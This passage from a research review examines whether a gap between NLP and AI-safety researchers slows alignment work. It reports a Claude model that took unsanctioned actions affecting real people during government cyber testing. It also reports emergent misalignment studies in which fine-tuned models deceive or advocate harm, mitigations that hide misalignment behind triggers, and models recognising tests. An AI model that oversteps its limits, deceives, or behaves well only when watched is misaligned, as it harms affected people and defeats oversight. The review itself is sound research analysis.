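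The benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it labeled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is unable to complete the tasks. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks could give a misleading impression of a model's safety.

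Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they were wrong at first to see a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. They didn't retest Chatbot Arena, TruthfulQA or sycophancy, so the figures for those in *Safetywashing* still describe 2024 models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together.

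Some newer tests separate truthfulness from general knowledge better than TruthfulQA did. AA-Omniscience, one of the main tests in *K2-Horizon*, gives one score for accuracy and another for avoiding hallucination. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 42.7 for accuracy and 7.4 for avoiding hallucination, while the largest K2-Horizon model scored 23.0 and 74.7. Across the eight models compared, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was −0.90. Eight models is a very small sample, and Wang and colleagues' mistake shows the risk of relying on one, but this truthfulness score clearly doesn't measure general knowledge.

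### The same test with different goals

Two groups can run the same benchmark and want different things from it. Suppose that two teams each give models A and B the same 1,000 harmful requests. Of these, 600 are obviously artificial, and 400 look like messages from real users. The table shows how many requests each model complies with:

| | Artificial requests (600) | Realistic requests (400) | All requests (1,000) |
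|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 (3%) | 12 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Model B | 0 (0%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2%) |

The first team wants a product that gives as few harmful answers as possible, so it compares the totals and chooses model B. The second team worries about models that behave well only when a request looks like a test. It compares the two kinds of request and prefers model A, because B stops behaving well when the requests look real. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as the realistic requests being more subtle, but the second team would want to investigate before trusting B.

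When two teams run the same benchmark, a coder also has to copy out the sentence in which each team interprets its score to find out whether they share a goal. This applies to GPQA too, since one paper may present a high score as a strength of its model, while another may use it as the starting point for an experiment on supervising experts.

### Whether anyone else checked the result

Adoption also matters because researchers who run another group's tests, or test another group's models, can find mistakes the original team missed. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that such checks are rare. Navaie mainly proposes a code of practice, but the paper includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

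None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such results are the subject. However, nine discussed their limitations in some detail.

Ten papers are far too few to describe a field, and Navaie coded them alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. None of the ten had independent checks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8% for how often papers have them. Navaie concludes that such checks can't be common, but this assumes the ten papers are typical. Navaie describes the full study as in progress, and its registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders. If it also found none in 30 papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

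This measure has a timing problem at any sample size, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own result. Independent checks usually appear later, in other papers. For example, about a year after the *Olmo 3* report, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7B model from different stages of training on two outside safety benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

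Training as a whole made the models much safer. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 7.6% for the final thinking model and 3.9% for the final instruction-following model. But the DPO stage increased unsafe answers in both versions. Ettinger and colleagues' own safety average for the 7B thinking model improved slightly after DPO, from 65.8 to 67.7. Both results can be right, since the tests differ, but a reader of the original report would not have suspected a problem.

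The *Olmo 3* report would get no credit for this check under Navaie's measure. A better measure would look for new tests of a work's models or claims in later papers that cite it, and record which group ran each test.

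## Judging whether a gap slows work on robust value alignment

A gap between NLP and safety researchers slows progress only if it leaves models less trustworthy than they would be if the two groups read each other's work. Even if the groups ignored each other completely, that might not happen. Nobody has measured the effect directly, so the case that a gap slows progress depends on how post-training fails and who finds the failures.

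### More than good average behaviour

A model has robust value alignment if it acts on the intended values in new situations, under pressure and as it grows more capable. An average score on familiar prompts measures very little of this. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Averaging all the runs would give a score of 79%, which would not show that the failures affected real people.

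Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards.

A system that behaves reliably can still do harm if its values are wrong. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) separates the technical question of how to align a system from the ethical question of which goals it should have. In the narrow technical sense, an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want, so a very capable one will pursue bad outcomes if those people are malicious. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, though it is discussing hypothetical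 systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work.

Values also conflict between groups and depend on context, which is why *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Safety-motivated researchers have mostly worked on making good behaviour robust, while much of the work at NLP venues is about whose preferences count. If the two research communities don't draw on each other, each may be working on only part of the problem.

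### Why a gap might do harm

The most obvious harm is repeated work, as happened in interpretability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI safety and AI ethics groups that share venues but misunderstand each other may also reinvent each other's ideas without citing them.

Repetition can be useful, though, because an independent rediscovery helps check the original result, and Navaie's pilot study found no outside replication for any of its ten alignment papers. But this only helps if somebody notices that two papers report the same thing, which is less likely when neither cites the other. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time researchers lose to duplication.

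A gap may also make it easier for safety researchers to overlook whose values they are aligning a model with. Smart and colleagues found that most alignment papers in their sample didn't define values or specify whose values counted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, which give affected people a say in how a system should work, were almost entirely absent from safety papers.

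RLHF already fits commercial assistants to the preferences of particular labellers, so the choice of whose values to give a model can't wait until somebody can instil values reliably. A safety researcher who thinks that debate is premature could make a better argument that reading NLP papers might not help much, since Dönmez and Falenska couldn't tell from the abstract what models were meant to be aligned to in a quarter of the papers in their corpus.

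The most serious charge is that NLP researchers develop post-training methods without testing them for the failures that safety researchers fear. This argument has three premises:

- Ordinary post-training can cause these failures.
- The usual tests miss them.
- NLP researchers would run better tests if they knew the safety literature.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

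The control experiments are the most informative. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the educational version contained almost the same text. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code. Other researchers have since caused the effect by training models on incorrect advice, reward hacking on harmless tasks, and even unusual aesthetic preferences.

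*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and strengthening them in a model with no fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Editing the model's weights after the fine-tuning didn't remove the misalignment. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, which is worrying for developers who mix training data from many sources.

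Other explanations remain open. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model already had, while *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given the original model. Domingues and colleagues note that nobody can test these explanations against each other yet, because each rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

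To make results comparable, they built a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice hasn't generalised if it merely gives more of it. For each behaviour, they calculated:

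shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 71% afterwards, the shift would be (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
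| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The models' scores differ widely, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B's score may be near zero because the training method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

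The evidence for the first premise is mixed. The fine-tuning method was ordinary, but the data were chosen to cause problems. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift. Reports that reward hacking in a company's real training runs also causes the effect are more relevant to ordinary post-training.

The second premise has better support. Most studies of emergent misalignment have used small sets of questions, often the original eight. On those eight questions, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. They also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest difference was usually in deception. Neither *Olmo 3* nor *K2-Horizon*, the two open-model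 reports discussed earlier, included deception in its main tests.

Training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives no warning that a model is becoming misaligned on other questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task. They found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions.

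These results weaken the case against NLP researchers in one respect, because the inadequate eight-question test came from AI safety research. An NLP researcher who had read the safety literature and used its standard test could still have missed a shift in deception.

### Shallow safety training

Safety training can also be shallow enough that a little more training undoes it. Domingues and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which small amounts of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. This differs from emergent misalignment, because a model that refuses less often may still behave normally when given harmless requests.

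NLP researchers knew about this problem by 2024, when *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* appeared at NAACL. Later tests of *Olmo 3* also showed that DPO increased unsafe answers on one benchmark. Both cases suggest that researchers who publish at NLP venues or work on post-training do not simply overlook safety failures.

Checking the training data is not a complete defence. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. The experiment shows that a filter can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers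 made the first model misaligned on purpose. The result is still relevant to post-training, which often uses text written by other models.

The third premise is untested because it is unclear how far post-training papers have taken up emergent misalignment. Nobody seems to have counted how many NLP-venue papers test a new method for the problem, and Dönmez and Falenska's corpus ends in August 2025, too early for most responses to Betley's work. Domingues and colleagues cite several attempts to prevent emergent misalignment, such as extra constraints during training, which reduce the effect but don't remove it. Some attempts only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears.

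At least one paper, by Domingues and colleagues at ETH Zürich, draws on both literatures. It takes its definition of emergent misalignment from a LessWrong post and cites ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset from ACL 2022.

### Why a gap might do little harm

The companies that train leading models employ both NLP and AI safety researchers, so the two groups can share knowledge without citing each other. Bowman went from NLP research to Anthropic, and InstructGPT's developers on OpenAI's alignment team knew at least some of the earlier NLP work. The Mythos 5 incident also suggests that ignorance is not always the cause, since Anthropic already knew about both alignment problems.

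This argument covers only part of the field. All eight models in EMERGE are openly available, so university groups and small companies can fine-tune them without a large laboratory's internal expertise. These groups depend much more on published research than large laboratories do.

Ideas can also spread without citations, as DPO spread to safety research. But a method spreads more easily than the reasons to distrust it, such as the risk of rewarding persuasive wrong answers. AI agents might help, since they can search both literatures, although the agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied mostly converged on the dominant methods.

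A third argument is that separate groups make different mistakes. Suppose each group's tests miss a given flaw 30% of the time, independently of the other group's. If both groups test the same model, they both miss the flaw 9% of the time. But if each group tests only its own models, each still misses it 30% of the time. Agreeing on a single set of tests doesn't help, because both groups then miss the flaw in the same cases. Separate groups are therefore most useful when they keep their own tests but run them on the same models.

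Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion about AI safety and AI ethics. They distinguish connecting communities, reconciling worldviews and working on shared problems, and they argue for the last. Merging the communities may not be feasible, because they have different priorities and funders, and it may not be desirable, because forcing them together could dilute independent lines of research.

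They propose two problems that the fields could share. The first is working out what an evaluation can and cannot establish. In each field, about three quarters of the few papers that engaged with the other field or combined both fields' concerns discussed the evidence behind safety claims. The second is how safeguards interfere with each other. They quote a paper reporting that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. An NLP researcher who studies bias and a safety researcher who studies refusals could both work on that problem without agreeing about the risk of human extinction.

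This proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show that the two fields share problems, but they don't show that joint work solves them faster. There were also few examples of joint work to learn from, because 95.4% of the papers were classed as disengaged.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed how well Anthropic, a leading AI company, can support its claims about alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular contexts was low.

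In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

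Limited capabilities offer only temporary protection. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

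The review doesn't support blaming this uncertainty on poor communication between NLP and safety researchers. Anthropic already employs people from both backgrounds, and hidden misalignment may be very difficult to detect however many papers people read. There is also no comparable company in which the two groups draw fully on each other's work, so nobody can tell what difference that would make.

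Secrecy is a more direct obstacle in at least one respect, because outside researchers can read and cite every public document and still miss relevant evidence. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Whether the remedies work

None of the usual proposals for bringing the groups together appears to have a measured effect on model robustness. ACL's interpretability track, the best precedent for a new conference track, didn't quickly draw mechanistic researchers away from their own forums. It may have helped later, or the separation might have lasted longer without it. AAAI's alignment track includes topics for both groups, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of what it changed.

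Attending the same venue doesn't guarantee that researchers discuss the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the two groups may hold separate panels and not engage with each other. They mention the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a recent effort to build a mixed community, and suggest joint PhD programmes, red-teaming groups and shared standards for peer review. They leave open which would work best.

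Shared benchmarks make results easier to compare, but they can also lead the groups using them to miss the same problems. The original eight questions on emergent misalignment had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in EMERGE, but explained only 28% of the variation in deception. A common benchmark would be safer if each group kept some tests of its own, especially since many existing safety benchmarks mostly track capability.

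A common vocabulary would make relevant papers easier to find. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want terms that separate disagreements about facts from conflicts over values, which could prevent some pointless arguments. But researchers can share a term and still measure different things, as they did with emergent misalignment. Adopting common terms would take little effort and is probably worth trying, though it's unlikely to achieve much by itself.

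### A study that could show cause

A before-and-after comparison could measure the effect of a new track, provided that it includes a similar conference without one. Suppose that ACL introduces a safety track and EMNLP doesn't. Researchers could record the share of alignment papers at each conference that run at least one test made by safety researchers. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
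|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, with the new track | 6% | 14% | +8 points |
| EMNLP, without it | 5% | 9% | +4 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two conferences' changes, 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points. Looking at ACL alone would have doubled the estimate, because interest in safety tests was rising anyway. The comparison assumes that the two conferences would otherwise have changed at the same rate, so the study should check whether their rates matched in several earlier years.

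The track might also attract papers that would otherwise have appeared at EMNLP, since the conferences draw on the same pool of reviewed submissions. That would change where papers appear without changing what researchers do, so the study should follow the same authors across all venues.

One new track would also probably have too few papers to give a clear answer, even though the field is growing. With 200 papers in each of the four cells, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +12 points. It would take roughly 735 papers per cell to exclude zero, but Dönmez and Falenska found only 497 alignment papers in more than three years of the entire Anthology.

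A randomised experiment would need fewer papers. ACL Rolling Review could randomly select half of the authors who submit alignment papers and send them a few relevant papers and tests from safety research along with their reviews. If 15% of 200 authors who received this material then ran one of the tests, compared with 5% of 200 who received only their reviews, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16.

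That would show whether the contact changed what researchers do, but not whether it improved alignment. To measure improvement, an independent team would have to train the same open models with the methods from both groups of papers, then run tests that none of the authors had seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's short training runs showed that this is affordable for small models.

The effect on the models could still be hard to detect. Suppose one author in ten improved their method because of the suggestions, and the failure rate of those methods fell from 40% to 20%. The average for the whole group would fall by only 2 percentage points. A stronger intervention, such as paying for every paper in one group to undergo the other side's tests before publication, would be more likely to produce a measurable difference.
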